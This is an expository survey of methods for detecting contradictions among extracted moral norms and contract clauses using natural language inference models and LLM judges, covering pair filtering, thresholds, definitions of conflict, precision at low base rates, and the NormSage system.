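# Detecting contradictions among extracted moral norms with natural language inference

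## How a program tests two norms for contradiction

A norm is a statement that some conduct is required, forbidden, permitted, good or bad. Language models can now extract hundreds of thousands of norms from advice columns, staff handbooks, newspaper editorials and online arguments, storing each one as a separate sentence. These extracted norms often seem to disagree, partly because the writers disagree, and partly because a sentence taken out of its source tends to lose the circumstances that limited it. Contradiction detection is the attempt to find the disagreeing pairs automatically. Most of its tools come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction, or neutral.

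### Rules-of-thumb

A common format for extracted norms is the "rule-of-thumb", a one-sentence judgment of an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." The format comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that crowd workers wrote by hand. The workers read one-line descriptions of about 104,000 real situations, taken from two Reddit forums, a corpus of short stories and the archive of the advice column Dear Abby, and were asked to write one to five rules for each. They produced 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them distinct. Each rule had to pair a judgment with an action, make sense to someone who had never seen the situation and be general enough to use again. A rule about sharing macaroni with a younger brother, for example, was too narrow. Workers then labelled the rules along 12 dimensions, including how many people would probably agree,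 how much social pressure surrounds the action and whether the action is legal.

Even rules about a single situation can conflict. Forbes and colleagues describe reporting a crime and being friends with your neighbour as conflicting norms for someone who wants to call the police on a neighbour. They treat moral dilemmas as made up of such conflicts.

Extraction programs produce norms in this format. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B human-written examples and had it derive rules-of-thumb from Chinese news reports, question-and-answer sites and web pages. The model derived "Raiding ancient tombs is immoral behavior" from a report of looted tombs in a cornfield.

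Rules collected from many such texts carry over their writers' disagreements. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, distilled principles for AI systems from many people's written values and reasons, and warned that these views may be redundant or conflicting. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated rules for robots from altered photographs and hospital injury reports. Rule sets that companies write for their own AI models also need checking for contradictions, which is the subject of *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). A system given two incompatible rules has to break one, and nobody will have decided which unless someone found the conflict beforehand.

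### From text to candidate pairs

The work has five steps: extract the norms, remove duplicates, choose which pairs to compare, classify each pair, and resolve the pairs that the classifier labels as contradictory. Each of these labeled pairs is called a flag, even if the label is wrong.

Much of the test depends on how the norms are extracted. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes extraction in detail, though for instructional documents (Wikipedia's neutrality policy, a Python style guide, the labour agreement of the National Basketball Association) rather than moral norms. A language model first copies out every passage that requires, forbids, recommends or permits something. It then splits the passages into single rules. A rule that applies "if A or B" becomes two rules, a rule that applies "if A and B" stays whole, and an exception stays attached to the rule it qualifies.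 Finally, the model rewrites each rule as a condition and an action, and adds the source passage and a few topic tags.

A program can find a false contradiction if it drops a norm's exceptions. Suppose a text advises readers to keep a friend's secrets except when the friend is in danger. If the program stores only "Keep your friends' secrets", that norm will conflict with "Tell someone if your friend is in danger", although the exception in the text had already reconciled the two. A rule-of-thumb has no separate slot for conditions, so the sentence itself must state its scope, meaning the people, actions and circumstances to which it applies.

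To remove duplicates, programs usually convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings receive similar lists. Bell and colleagues grouped their candidate principles this way and had a language model summarise the most central members of each group. Wu and colleagues used a simpler comparison of word frequencies for their final pass, dropping rules with a similarity above 0.9, and ended with 257,609 rules. With a loose threshold, either method may delete a conflict before anyone has looked for it, because a norm and its negation share nearly all their words and can be scored as almost identical.

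The next step is to choose which pairs of norms to compare. NLI research mostly skips this step because benchmarks come with pairs already chosen, but *CLASH* (2026), a study of contradictions across policy documents, points out that real collections do not. A set of *n* norms contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 33 billion for the 257,609 rules of Wu and colleagues. Classifying that many pairs with a large model is impractical, so systems filter them first. Wu and colleagues kept only pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.5, reasoning that two rules must be about related things to contradict each other. Sun and colleagues compare only rules that share a topic tag.

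Every filter of this kind loses real conflicts, and the losses go unnoticed unless someone tests for them. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of factual claims, only 84.2% of a set of independently worded contradictions passed the similarity filter. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for promises in website privacy policies that the same policy undercuts elsewhere. Brackin then did a second run without the similarity cut-off and found that pairs below it were contradictory at roughly the same rate as pairs above it. The share of companies with at least one contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3% in the 2026 collection of policies. Neither result concerns moral norms, but both suggest caution about assuming that conflicting sentences resemble each other.

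### Three probabilities and a threshold

An NLI model reads the two sentences of a pair together, calling one the premise and the other the hypothesis. It computes a raw score *z* for each of the three labels and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For contradiction the formula is

*p*(contradiction) = exp(*z*_con) / [exp(*z*_ent) + exp(*z*_neu) + exp(*z*_con)].

A pair might score 0.02 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.90 for contradiction. The user picks a threshold, and the program flags every pair whose contradiction probability reaches it. Brackin set the threshold at 0.5, and Wu and colleagues set it at 0.8. Raising the threshold discards correct flags along with mistaken ones.

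A score of 0.90 reflects how closely the two norms resemble the pairs that annotators labeled contradictory in the training data, usually two large general-purpose collections named SNLI and MultiNLI. It does not mean there is a 90% chance that the norms conflict. The models are less accurate on other kinds of text. Brackin cites accuracy above 90% on general benchmarks for models trained on these collections, but 66.34% for one such model on a test of entailment in statute law.

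Wu and colleagues print four flagged pairs of norms as representative. "You should value human life over animal life" and "All species deserve to survive" received a contradiction probability of 0.9969, plausibly because they would conflict over a cull or an animal experiment. But "Respect everyone" and "You should respect dogs" received 0.9914, and it is hard to think of a situation in which respecting dogs conflicts with respecting people. "Respecting employer's property is important" and "You should respect your own property" scored 0.8985, and a norm about staying humble and a norm about maintaining honour scored 0.8148. Raising the threshold would not help much, since any value high enough to exclude the pair about dogs would also exclude the last two pairs and leave only one of the four.

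Wu and colleagues obtained 80,901 flags in this way. They did not try to settle them, because they wanted material for moral dilemmas. For each pair, a language model wrote five scenarios in which following one rule meant compromising the other, 404,505 in all. When 17 models answered a sample of 10,998 scenarios, at least two models gave different answers in 65.4% of cases. This is fair evidence that the scenarios are divisive, but weaker evidence that the flags are correct, since a capable writer told to invent a dilemma can probably find one for almost any two duties.

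### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives two norms with written instructions on what counts as a conflict. The prompt that Sun and colleagues use offers five answers: the two rules are duplicates, one is a special case of the other, they overlap, they conflict, or they are independent. Under this prompt, two rules conflict if both can apply to the same input and they prescribe incompatible actions. The judge also writes a one-sentence explanation.

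Training labels fix an NLI model's definition of contradiction, whereas a judge's definition is written in the prompt, where anyone can read and change it. Brackin's prompt, for instance, instructs the judge to reject pairs that concern different user groups or products, and pairs in which hedged wording leaves room for the practice. Judges do not follow such instructions reliably. Brackin found that the panel had confirmed some pairs that concerned different products.

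A judge also lacks a useful way to adjust how strict it is. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the system was set to discard any reported conflict in which the judge's confidence was below 0.40. On two test sets, that confidence never fell below 0.85, so the cut-off made no difference.

Because LLM judges cost more to run than an NLI model, some systems use an NLI model to narrow down the pairs first. In Brackin's study, the policies of 123 companies yielded 95,585 pairs of a promise and a practice. Filters for topic, actor and similarity left 3,965, of which the NLI model flagged 704. A stricter similarity cut-off reduced these, and 293 pairs, including 30 left over from an earlier run, went to a panel of three LLM judges. Almost all of the 293 had an NLI score in favour of contradiction, but a majority of the panel confirmed only 32, just under 11%, and the judges were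 unanimous on 12 of those. No independent experts have checked the panel's verdicts.

The last step is to resolve the flagged contradictions, which can be as simple as showing them to a person. *SAGE* (2026), a system that turns company guidelines into a store of rules, sends the rules it flags to human reviewers. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes an automatic method that gives some norms priority and modifies or removes others.

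No published study appears to run all five steps on norms from a language model's training corpus. The closest work on such a corpus is *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022). It uses C4, a web crawl that developers have used to train language models, and collects 1.1 million assertions about cultures, religions and occupations in 60,000 clusters. Many of these assertions describe customs ("Lawyers wear suits to look professional") rather than judge conduct. The system uses an NLI model to sort sentences by topic, but has no step that looks for contradictions. Wu and colleagues get as far as flagging contradictions between moral norms, but they took the norms from sources they selected themselves.

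### Three things called contradiction

LLM judges can use different definitions of contradiction. *LegalWiz* (2025), a system for legal documents, prompts GPT-4o to judge whether both statements can be true at once, while Sun and colleagues use a prompt about whether anyone could follow both. For norms, these two questions can have different answers. A third definition, that the norms express opposite attitudes to the same action, differs from both.

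Two factual claims ordinarily count as contradictory if they "cannot both be true at the same time," the definition used in *No More Free Lunch* (2026). *No More Free Lunch* tests how well language models find contradictions in growing collections of medical claims, and one of its examples pairs a finding that smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer with a finding that smoking raises the risk. NLI models are trained on this notion of contradiction too, but it fits norms badly. In *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017) follow the legal theorist Hans Kelsen in denying that norms have truth values. People can obey a rule, break it or judge it by another rule, but the rule itself is neither true nor false. One way around this is to read a rule-of-thumb as a report of what some community accepts, which is close to how Forbes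 and colleagues intend theirs. But then "Tipping is rude" and "Tipping is expected" may both be true, each of a different country, so they would no longer contradict each other.

Opposite attitudes are closer to what people mean by moral disagreement. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) defines a norm as an agent's evaluative attitude towards a behaviour in a context. Two norms conflict directly when the behaviours are equivalent, the contexts intersect and the evaluations are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues list "Surrogacy is unethical" and "It's good to help others have children via surrogacy" as contrasting rules, and the pair nearly fits this definition. Norms can also conflict when their behaviours only partly match. An obligation to help your sister seems to conflict with a prohibition on helping her cook, but only over cooking.

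Two rules can also conflict because nobody can follow both in the same situation. Braga and colleagues give the example of a soldier who has orders to kill and a moral obligation not to. The soldier's rules also express opposed attitudes, but rules can conflict without doing so. "Keep your promises" and "Help people who are hurt" express approval of two different things, and most people would accept both. They conflict only for someone who comes across an accident on the way to a promised meeting. Nothing in the two sentences reveals this, so an NLI model that labels the pair neutral is correct by the standards of its task. Wu and colleagues were looking for this kind of conflict, in which positively framed rules express different principles and become incompatible in a shared context. However, they used a model trained to detect statements that can't both be true, which may explain some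 of the odder pairs it flagged.

A workable standard is that two norms really conflict if, in some possible situation, both apply and give incompatible guidance. If the program flags any other pair, that is a false alarm. However, a reader can interpret "some possible situation" broadly enough to cover most pairs of duties, and two annotators who interpret it differently will disagree about whether the same flag is correct.

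### Permissions

Permissions are a problem for any definition of contradiction based on whether someone can follow both rules. O(*a*) is an obligation to do *a*, O(¬*a*) is a prohibition, or obligation not to do *a*, and P(*a*) is a permission to do *a*. Nobody can satisfy both O(*a*) and O(¬*a*), because a person either does *a* or doesn't. But a person can comply with both O(¬*a*) and P(*a*) by not doing *a*. For example, the contrasting rules that Wu and colleagues list include "Do not sell drugs" and "It's fine to sell drugs." A person who never sells drugs obeys the prohibition and does nothing that the permission rules out.

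A test of joint compliance therefore finds no conflict here, and Braga and colleagues conclude that it cannot detect conflicts involving permissions. They adopt a fix from the legal philosopher H. Hamner Hill, who replaced obedience with conformity in the test. A permission has two conformity statements, one for the agent who uses it and one for the agent who does not. The prohibition clashes with the first, which is enough for a conflict. Hill reserves "contradiction" for duties that nobody can fulfil together and calls the clash between a prohibition and a permission a "collision".

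Most detection systems simply count the pair as a conflict, and there is a practical case for doing so. The two norms give the action different deontic statuses (obligatory, optional or forbidden), so someone who asks whether selling drugs is acceptable gets opposite answers. But a permission can also be an exception to a rule. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods*, for example, a permission generally overrides an obligation, as when a worker requests a day off. A program given only the two sentences often cannot determine whether the permission is meant as an exception.

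### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can produce flags that are almost all mistakes. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 norms, which make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and 100 of these pairs are real conflicts. A detector that finds 90% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 499,400 pairs raises 90 correct flags and 4,994 false ones. Only about 1.8% of its 5,084 flags are correct.

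That last figure is the precision, the share of flags that are real conflicts. Recall is the share of real conflicts that the detector flags, here 90%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 3.5% in this example. Accuracy over all pairs would still be 99%, so it is a poor measure of the detector when real conflicts are rare. For at least half the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 5,500 harmless pairs.

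Filtering the pairs beforehand helps because most of the 499,500 are unrelated, but the remaining pairs are harder to classify because they share a subject. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the judge wrongly flagged 11.3% of the factual pairs in which one text supported the other, and 30.7% of those in which the text neither supported nor refuted the claim. The table applies the lower rate to a hypothetical filter that keeps 5,000 pairs, including 80 of the 100 real conflicts.

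| Pairs tested | Real conflicts among them | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 499,500 | 100 | 1% | 90 | 4,994 | 1.8% | 90% | 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 80 | 1% | 72 | 49 | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 80 | 11.3% | 72 | 556 | 11% | 72% | 20% |

Published precision figures depend on the share of real conflicts among the pairs tested. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested its judge on 617 pairs of document passages and reported 95.1% precision and 78.7% recall. The judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 396 harmless pairs, or 2.3%, more than twice the rate in the example of the 1,000 norms. Its precision was high because more than a third of the pairs were real conflicts. If both its error rates held on all 499,500 pairs in that example, its precision would be about 0.7%.

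## Contract clauses: the first norm pairs tested with NLI models

Much of the early work on norm pairs used business contracts, which are an easier case than moral norms. A clause normally names the party it binds and uses a modal verb to state what that party must, may or must not do. Clauses that might conflict are also in the same document, so they are in force at the same time. The scores from this work apply only to contract clauses and are now outdated, since later systems check contracts with language-model verifiers.

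### Party, modal verb, action

Aires (2016), in *Identifying Potential Conflicts Between Norms in Contracts*, built a system to look for norm conflicts in contracts written in ordinary language, and knew of no earlier one. *Norm conflict identification in contracts* (Aires, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2017) describes it more fully. The system treats any sentence containing "may", "can", "must", "ought", "will" or "shall" as a norm. On 92 hand-labelled Australian contracts, this rule found 98% of the norms with 79% precision. Gao and Singh (2014), in *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts*, also checked one contract and found a modal verb or another signal word, such as "agree", in 63 of its 66 norms.

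The system then reduces each norm to a party, a deontic status and an action. The party is the name before the modal verb, and the action is the text after it. "Can" and "may" signal a permission, the other four verbs signal an obligation, and any of the six followed by "not" signals a prohibition. The system flags two norms if they bind the same party, differ in deontic status and have similar actions. "Purchaser must pay the product taxes" and "Purchaser may pay the taxes applied to the product" meet all three conditions.

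To compare two actions, the program scores each word of the shorter one. A word scores 1 if it appears in the same position in the other action and 0.7 if it appears in a different position. Any other word is scored by its similarity to its closest match in the other action, according to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The program divides the total by the average length of the two actions and flags the pair if the result is at least 0.6. The measure is crude. It gives "It is a dog" and "It is a log" a similarity of 0.85, and it rates "Red alcoholic drink" as closer to "An English dictionary" (0.43) than to "A bottle of wine" (0.31).

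Few rules-of-thumb would pass the first step. "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" contains none of the six verbs and names nobody. Even "You should respect dogs" would fail, because "should" is not one of the six.

A shared document helps in other ways too. The 16 contracts in the main test produced only 11,928 pairs of norms, compared with about 33 billion for the rules that Wu and colleagues collected. A defined term such as "Products" keeps one meaning within a contract, whereas two strangers on a forum may not mean the same thing by "respect". Clauses that clash also leave the parties who signed with a problem to fix, while forum posts that clash may only show that their writers disagree.

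### A corpus of planted conflicts

Aires and colleagues found no collection of real conflicts in contracts, so they asked two volunteers to create some. A program picked a random norm from a random contract and copied it, a volunteer edited the copy until it conflicted with the original, and the program inserted the edited copy into the contract. The first volunteer changed only the modal verb and made 94 conflicts. The second also reworded the action, which took longer, and made 17.

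The system found 74 of the first set and 12 of the second, or 78% of the 111. The paper reports this figure as accuracy, but it is recall, because it doesn't account for false alarms. A separate test of the similarity threshold does include false alarms, though it uses a total of 121 conflicts instead of 111. At the chosen threshold of 0.6, the system found 80 of these and raised 21 false alarms, for a precision of 79% and a recall of 66%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 caught three more conflicts but added 168 false alarms. These figures probably overstate the system's performance slightly, because the team chose the threshold using the same planted conflicts it tested the system on.

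Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, extended the corpus to 228 conflicting pairs, including the original 111, and 11,329 non-conflicting pairs. They sorted the conflicts into four types, adapting a typology that the legal scholar Seyed-Ali Sadat-Akhavi devised for treaties.

| Type | Conflicts | What clashes | Example pair, shortened |
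|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic-modality | 97 | The modal verbs, in otherwise matching sentences | The specifications may be amended by a design release process / The specifications shall not be amended by it |
| Deontic-structure | 61 | The deontic statuses, in differently worded sentences | All inquiries about the products shall be directed to Buyer / Seller may not redirect inquiries about them |
| Deontic-object | 30 | The actions or their details, with the same deontic status | Autotote shall supply a prototype by May 1, 1998 / Autotote shall supply it by June 12, 1998 |
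| Object-conditional | 40 | A condition in one clause and the action in the other | The facility shall meet all legal standards / It ought to follow them only if previously agreed |

The team did not check the conflicts the volunteers created, assuming they were genuine, but some are doubtful. In one pair, Autotote can meet both deadlines by delivering on or before May 1, and the clauses differ only on whether a delivery between the two dates is late. In another pair, one clause rules out adjusting the invoice cost for promotional discounts and denies the customer any right to them. The other denies the customer those discounts if the cost is adjusted. A supplier that never adjusts the cost and never grants the discounts complies with both, yet the corpus lists the pair as an object-conditional conflict. A system that labels the pair as not conflicting is therefore marked wrong, even though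 its answer seems better.

### From parsed clauses to sentence pairs

The next systems learned from labelled pairs of whole sentences instead of looking for parties and modal verbs. In *Norm Conflict Identification using Deep Learning*, Aires and Meneguzzi turned each pair of norms into a grid, with one norm's characters as rows and the other's as columns, up to 200 each. A cell contains 1 where the two characters match and 0 elsewhere, so an edited copy of a norm produces long diagonal runs of 1s. They then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model designed for images, to classify the grids as conflicts or non-conflicts.

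Its mean accuracy was 84% over ten rounds of testing, ranging from 71% to 95%. But the test data contained 104 conflicts and only 104 of the 204,443 harmless pairs, so the figure does not show how many flagged pairs would be real conflicts in a full contract.

For the 2019 classifier, Aires and colleagues used sentence embeddings. A program called Sent2Vec represents a sentence *S* as the average of the vectors of its parts,

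*v*_S = (1/|*R*(*S*)|) Σ *v*_w,

where *R*(*S*) is the list of words in the sentence and *v*_w is the vector for word *w*. The team joined the two norms' vectors end to end and trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundaries that best separate labelled examples. It had to assign each pair to one of the four conflict types or to a fifth class for harmless pairs. Accuracy was 70% and F1 was 66%, against 63% and 61% for the character-grid network retrained on the same task. Using the difference between the two vectors instead of joining them worked much worse, with an F1 of 42%.

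The older network was still better at the simpler task of detecting whether a pair conflicts at all. In a companion paper, *Classification of Contractual Conflicts via Learning of Semantic Representations*, Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019) reported an F1 of 85% for the network and 77% for the support vector machine. One likely reason is that the volunteers started every planted conflict from a copy of an existing norm. The network tends to label two norms as conflicting when they begin with the same characters, which is useful in this corpus but would be much less useful for norms that people had written independently.

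The group also built a tool for reviewing contracts, described in *ConCon* (Aires, Granada and Meneguzzi, 2019). It ranks potential conflicts and leaves the decision about them to the reader.

### Running an NLI model on the corpus

In *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*, Ichida and Meneguzzi (2020) treated norm pairs as an NLI problem, mainly because SNLI contains 570,000 labelled pairs, while the contract corpus had 228 conflicts. They trained a transformer on SNLI alone, and it reached 82.1% accuracy on the SNLI test set. A similar but larger model pretrained on unlabelled text scored 89.9%.

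SNLI was an awkward choice for contracts because its sentences describe photographs, all in the present tense, and give a model little practice with "shall" or "will". Ichida and Meneguzzi acknowledged this limitation. They ran the model on conflicting pairs in both directions, because one sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. They published scores for selected pairs but no overall results for contracts, such as precision or recall. The table shows seven of the pairs, all labeled as conflicts in the corpus, with the first clause as premise.

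| Clause pair, shortened | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autotote will own the rights to the prototypes / Autotote shall not own them | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Medica shall maintain records / Medica is not obliged to maintain records | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Teknika will notify LSI that it considers a Triggering Event has occurred / Teknika shall not notify LSI of any regular event | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
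| Hershey will cooperate in no shipping procedures / Hershey will cooperate in all shipping procedures | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Customer will notify USF a set number of days before special promotions / Customer should notify USF of special promotions | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| The arbitration shall be in Tampa / The arbitration shall be in St. Petersburg, Florida | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Taxes shall appear as separate items on the invoice / If shipping products, taxes shall appear along the other items | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

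The four pairs with high contradiction scores all contain "not" or "no", and the other three contain neither. This fits Ichida and Meneguzzi's conclusion that the model relied on modal verbs and negation words and tended to ignore the actions. The arbitration pair is the clearest failure. Its sentences differ only in the city, and the model gave entailment a score of 0.92, although a hearing in Tampa does not satisfy a clause that requires St. Petersburg.

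The model also had trouble when the negation was in the premise instead of the hypothesis. The order of two norms does not affect whether they conflict, but swapping them can change the output of a detector with this weakness.

The model's output is not always wrong when it differs from the corpus label. A customer who gives USF the required notice before a promotion has also notified USF of the promotion, so entailment is a reasonable label for that pair. On the Teknika pair, the contradiction score of 0.98 matches the corpus label, but the label is doubtful because Teknika can obey both clauses if a "Triggering Event" is something other than a "regular event".

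Pairs of an obligation and a permission raise a more general difficulty. For "Purchaser shall be responsible for all property taxes" and the same clause with "may", the model gave entailment 0.96 in one direction and 0.88 in the other. In two more such pairs, it again gave most of the probability to entailment or neutral, and at most 0.17 to contradiction. If "may" means only that an action is allowed, "shall" does entail "may", because being obliged to do *a* implies being allowed to do it (O(*a*) implies P(*a*)). The corpus uses "may" in the stronger sense that the party is free to do the action or not, so the clauses conflict over whether the action is optional. A better NLI model would not remove this kind of miss, because it depends on which sense of "may" is used.

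### What general NLI data added

*Multi-Model Approach to Identify Potential Problems in a Contract* (Ichida, 2020), a master's thesis by the same first author, directly measured the benefit of NLI training by comparing two versions of XLNet, a language model pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Ichida trained one version only on the contract conflicts, and the other first on MultiNLI, whose 433,000 pairs cover ten kinds of speech and writing, and then on the contract conflicts.

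Both versions beat the embedding classifier's 70% accuracy on the five-class task. The model classified 42 of 46 test pairs correctly (91%) without MultiNLI and 43 (93%) with it. The difference was not statistically significant. The test set was too small to rule out a modest benefit from MultiNLI, but most of the improvement over the 2019 classifier must have come from something else, probably XLNet's earlier training on unlabelled text.

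Ichida also ran a model trained only on the NLI task, with no contract training, on a selection of the corpus. With the norms in their original order, it labelled 57 of 91 deontic-modality conflicts and 41 of 53 deontic-structure conflicts as contradictions, a combined recall of 68%. It also labelled 27 of 184 harmless pairs as contradictions, a false-alarm rate of nearly 15%. About 1% of the pairs in the 2017 threshold test were conflicts. If the model had the same error rates on a set with that proportion of conflicts, fewer than 5% of the pairs it flagged would be real conflicts.

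Most of the false contradictions could be traced to particular words. Of the 48 harmless pairs labelled as contradictions, 38 contained at least one of the words most strongly associated with contradiction in MultiNLI, such as "no", "never" and "any". Ichida connects this with a finding by Gururangan and colleagues, who trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and 53% of MultiNLI pairs, where guessing among the three labels would get about a third. The people who wrote contradictory sentences for these datasets had often simply added a negation. In a contract, though, "not" usually marks a prohibition, and most prohibitions don't contradict anything else in the document.

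The model made a different error with deadlines. It labelled the two Autotote clauses a contradiction in both directions, with more than 85% confidence, although meeting the earlier deadline guarantees meeting the later one. The corpus labels the pair a conflict, so simply comparing the model's answer with that label would count it as correct.

Planted conflicts remained standard in this field for years. Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, in *Clash-of-Leges*, cite a survey in which 87% of the conflict cases were wholly or partly artificial. Their dataset, published in 2025, covers legislation instead of contracts and takes 632 conflicts from rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court. The non-conflicting pairs come from cases in which the court rejected an alleged conflict, which makes them a harder test than clauses paired at random.

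## NormSage: contradictions between norms extracted from conversations

Norms in conversations are harder to compare than contract clauses. Speakers rarely state the norms they follow, so a program has to infer them, and norms inferred from two speakers may belong to different cultures. Fung, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) built NORMSAGE, a system that infers norms from dialogue in English and Chinese. They designed it to help people communicate across cultures rather than to find contradictions, and they ran an NLI model on pairs of norms only to choose material for one of their tests.

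### From dialogue to stored norms

NormSage (2022) gives the language model GPT-3 a piece of dialogue, from sources such as television series and text messages, and asks about the norms behind it. To obtain norms for particular cultures, the system first has GPT-3 list each speaker's culture. For the comedy *Outsourced*, GPT-3 read a plot summary and labelled Todd Anderson as American and Puro as Indian. The system then includes these labels in the question about norms.

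Each candidate norm has to pass three filters:

- GPT-3 judges whether the norm is correct, with a threshold of 0.7.
- GPT-3 judges whether the norm bears on the dialogue, with a threshold of 0.6.
- The system removes a norm as a duplicate if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of another norm.

The resulting collection, NormsKB, holds more than 20,500 distinct norms, of which 1,250 are specific to a culture.

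The correctness filter is useful because a norm that nobody holds could conflict with many that people do hold. In a test on 100 norms, half of them correct, GPT-3 was 81% accurate and T0pp, another language model, was 82% accurate. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to accept norms it generated.

But the filter could also hide disagreement. The crowd workers who rated norms for correctness had to say whether people agree that the norm holds, so a filter that follows this standard may drop the less popular side of a dispute. The test probably would not have revealed this, because it included only norms that at least three workers had labelled the same way.

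### Flagged pairs from different cultures

To test the culture-specific norms, Fung and colleagues used BART-large-MNLI, a language model trained on the MultiNLI collection. They ran it on pairs of norms, one from each of two cultures. For each scenario, they sampled 10 pairs that the model labelled as contradictions. They then hid the culture names and asked annotators familiar with both cultures to match each norm to its culture.

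| Cultures compared | Series | Cultures identified correctly | Rating of the norms (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Taiwanese | *Fresh off the Boat* | 74% | 4.2 |
| American and Indian | *Outsourced* | 82% | 4.0 |
| Western and Muslim | *Citizen Khan* | 91% | 4.5 |
| African American and Caucasian American | *Black-ish* | 73% | 4.0 |

The average accuracy was 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators also agreed with each other fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 60.8%. This statistic is

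κ = (*P* − *P*_e) / (1 − *P*_e),

where *P* is the rate at which two annotators give the same answer and *P*_e is the rate expected by chance. If both answers were equally common, *P*_e would be 0.5 and a kappa of 0.608 would mean that two annotators agreed about 80% of the time.

These results are evidence that the norms carry recognisable information about culture, but nobody checked whether the norms in a pair conflict. A norm about tipping waiters and a norm about taking off your shoes in a temple would be easy to assign to the United States and India, but anyone can follow both. The sample also contained no pairs that the NLI model had labelled neutral, so we can't tell whether the pairs it flagged differed from the rest. With only 10 pairs per scenario, the gap between 73% and 91% may be partly chance.

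Some of the accuracy may come from stereotypes. The four series are comedies about cultural differences, and the prompts included each speaker's culture. Fung and colleagues warn that people may find some of the norms stereotypical.

NormSage attributes some of the annotators' errors to subjective items, such as norms about whether African Americans or Caucasian Americans are more likely to discuss controversial topics. Two opposite statements of this kind would contradict each other as descriptions of what people do rather than as rules about what they should do.

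### Keeping the culture label

NormSage includes an American norm and an Indian norm about guests who decline food. Suppose a program stored two such norms without their cultures, as "Hosts should accept it when a guest declines food" and "Hosts should keep offering food when a guest declines." No host can do both, so flagging a contradiction would seem correct. If the program also recorded that the first norm applies only to American hosts and the second only to Indian hosts, the flag would disappear, although the norms would still conflict for a host who belongs to both cultures.

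A program can keep the label as part of the norm's identity. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI agents that share what they have stored. In its example, "Customer data must be retained for seven years" counts as two claims if one copy applies in the European Union and the other in the United States. If an NLI model labels claims from different jurisdictions as contradictory, the system still records the contradiction, along with both scopes, so that someone can later decide whether the claims really conflict.

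Culture labels can be too coarse to show whether two norms contradict each other. NormSage does not distinguish between levels of culture, such as Cantonese and Chinese, and uses whatever label the source suggests. Two norms labelled "Chinese" may therefore come from communities with different customs. Even within one community, they may concern different situations.

### Comparing a conversation with a norm

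BART-MNLI was 32% accurate on another of the paper's tests, about the same as guessing among three answers. That test compared conversations with norms rather than norms with each other, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the flagged pairs.

The test used 100 pairs of a dialogue and a norm, divided about equally between three labels. "Entail" meant that a speaker followed the norm, "contradict" that a speaker broke it, and "irrelevant" that the norm had no bearing on the dialogue. In one example, Mr. Khan demands to see "the proper manager" and does not let the man he is talking to, who is the manager, speak. NormSage labelled this as contradicting a norm about listening to others. But Mr. Khan's behaviour breaks the norm without disputing it. A norm that contradicted it would permit or recommend talking over people.

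Two other NLI models, one of them trained on dialogue, did no better, scoring 33% each. GPT-3 scored 68%, and 80% when the prompt specified which speaker to judge. The choice of speaker matters because one speaker may break a norm that another is defending.

BART-MNLI also did badly on a simpler version of the task, in which it only had to classify the norm as relevant or irrelevant to the dialogue. Its accuracy was 36%, while always answering "relevant" would have scored about 67%. Its scores on both versions are roughly what a model would get by labeling nearly everything irrelevant. BART-MNLI was trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, so it may have failed to connect a long dialogue with an abstract rule.

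A pair of norms resembles the model's training data more than a dialogue paired with a norm does, so the model might do better on norm pairs. Fung and colleagues did not measure this, and their result is a reason to test such a model on norm pairs before relying on the contradictions it flags.

### How duplicate removal can delete a conflict

NormSage's duplicate filter relies on cosine similarity,

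cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when the embeddings *u* and *v* point in the same direction. "You should correct your boss in public" and "You should not correct your boss in public" differ by a single word, and if their similarity is above 0.95, the program keeps only one of them.

It is unknown whether NormSage lost norms in this way, because nobody appears to have counted the opposed norms it removed. The risk is an inference from studies of other kinds of sentences.

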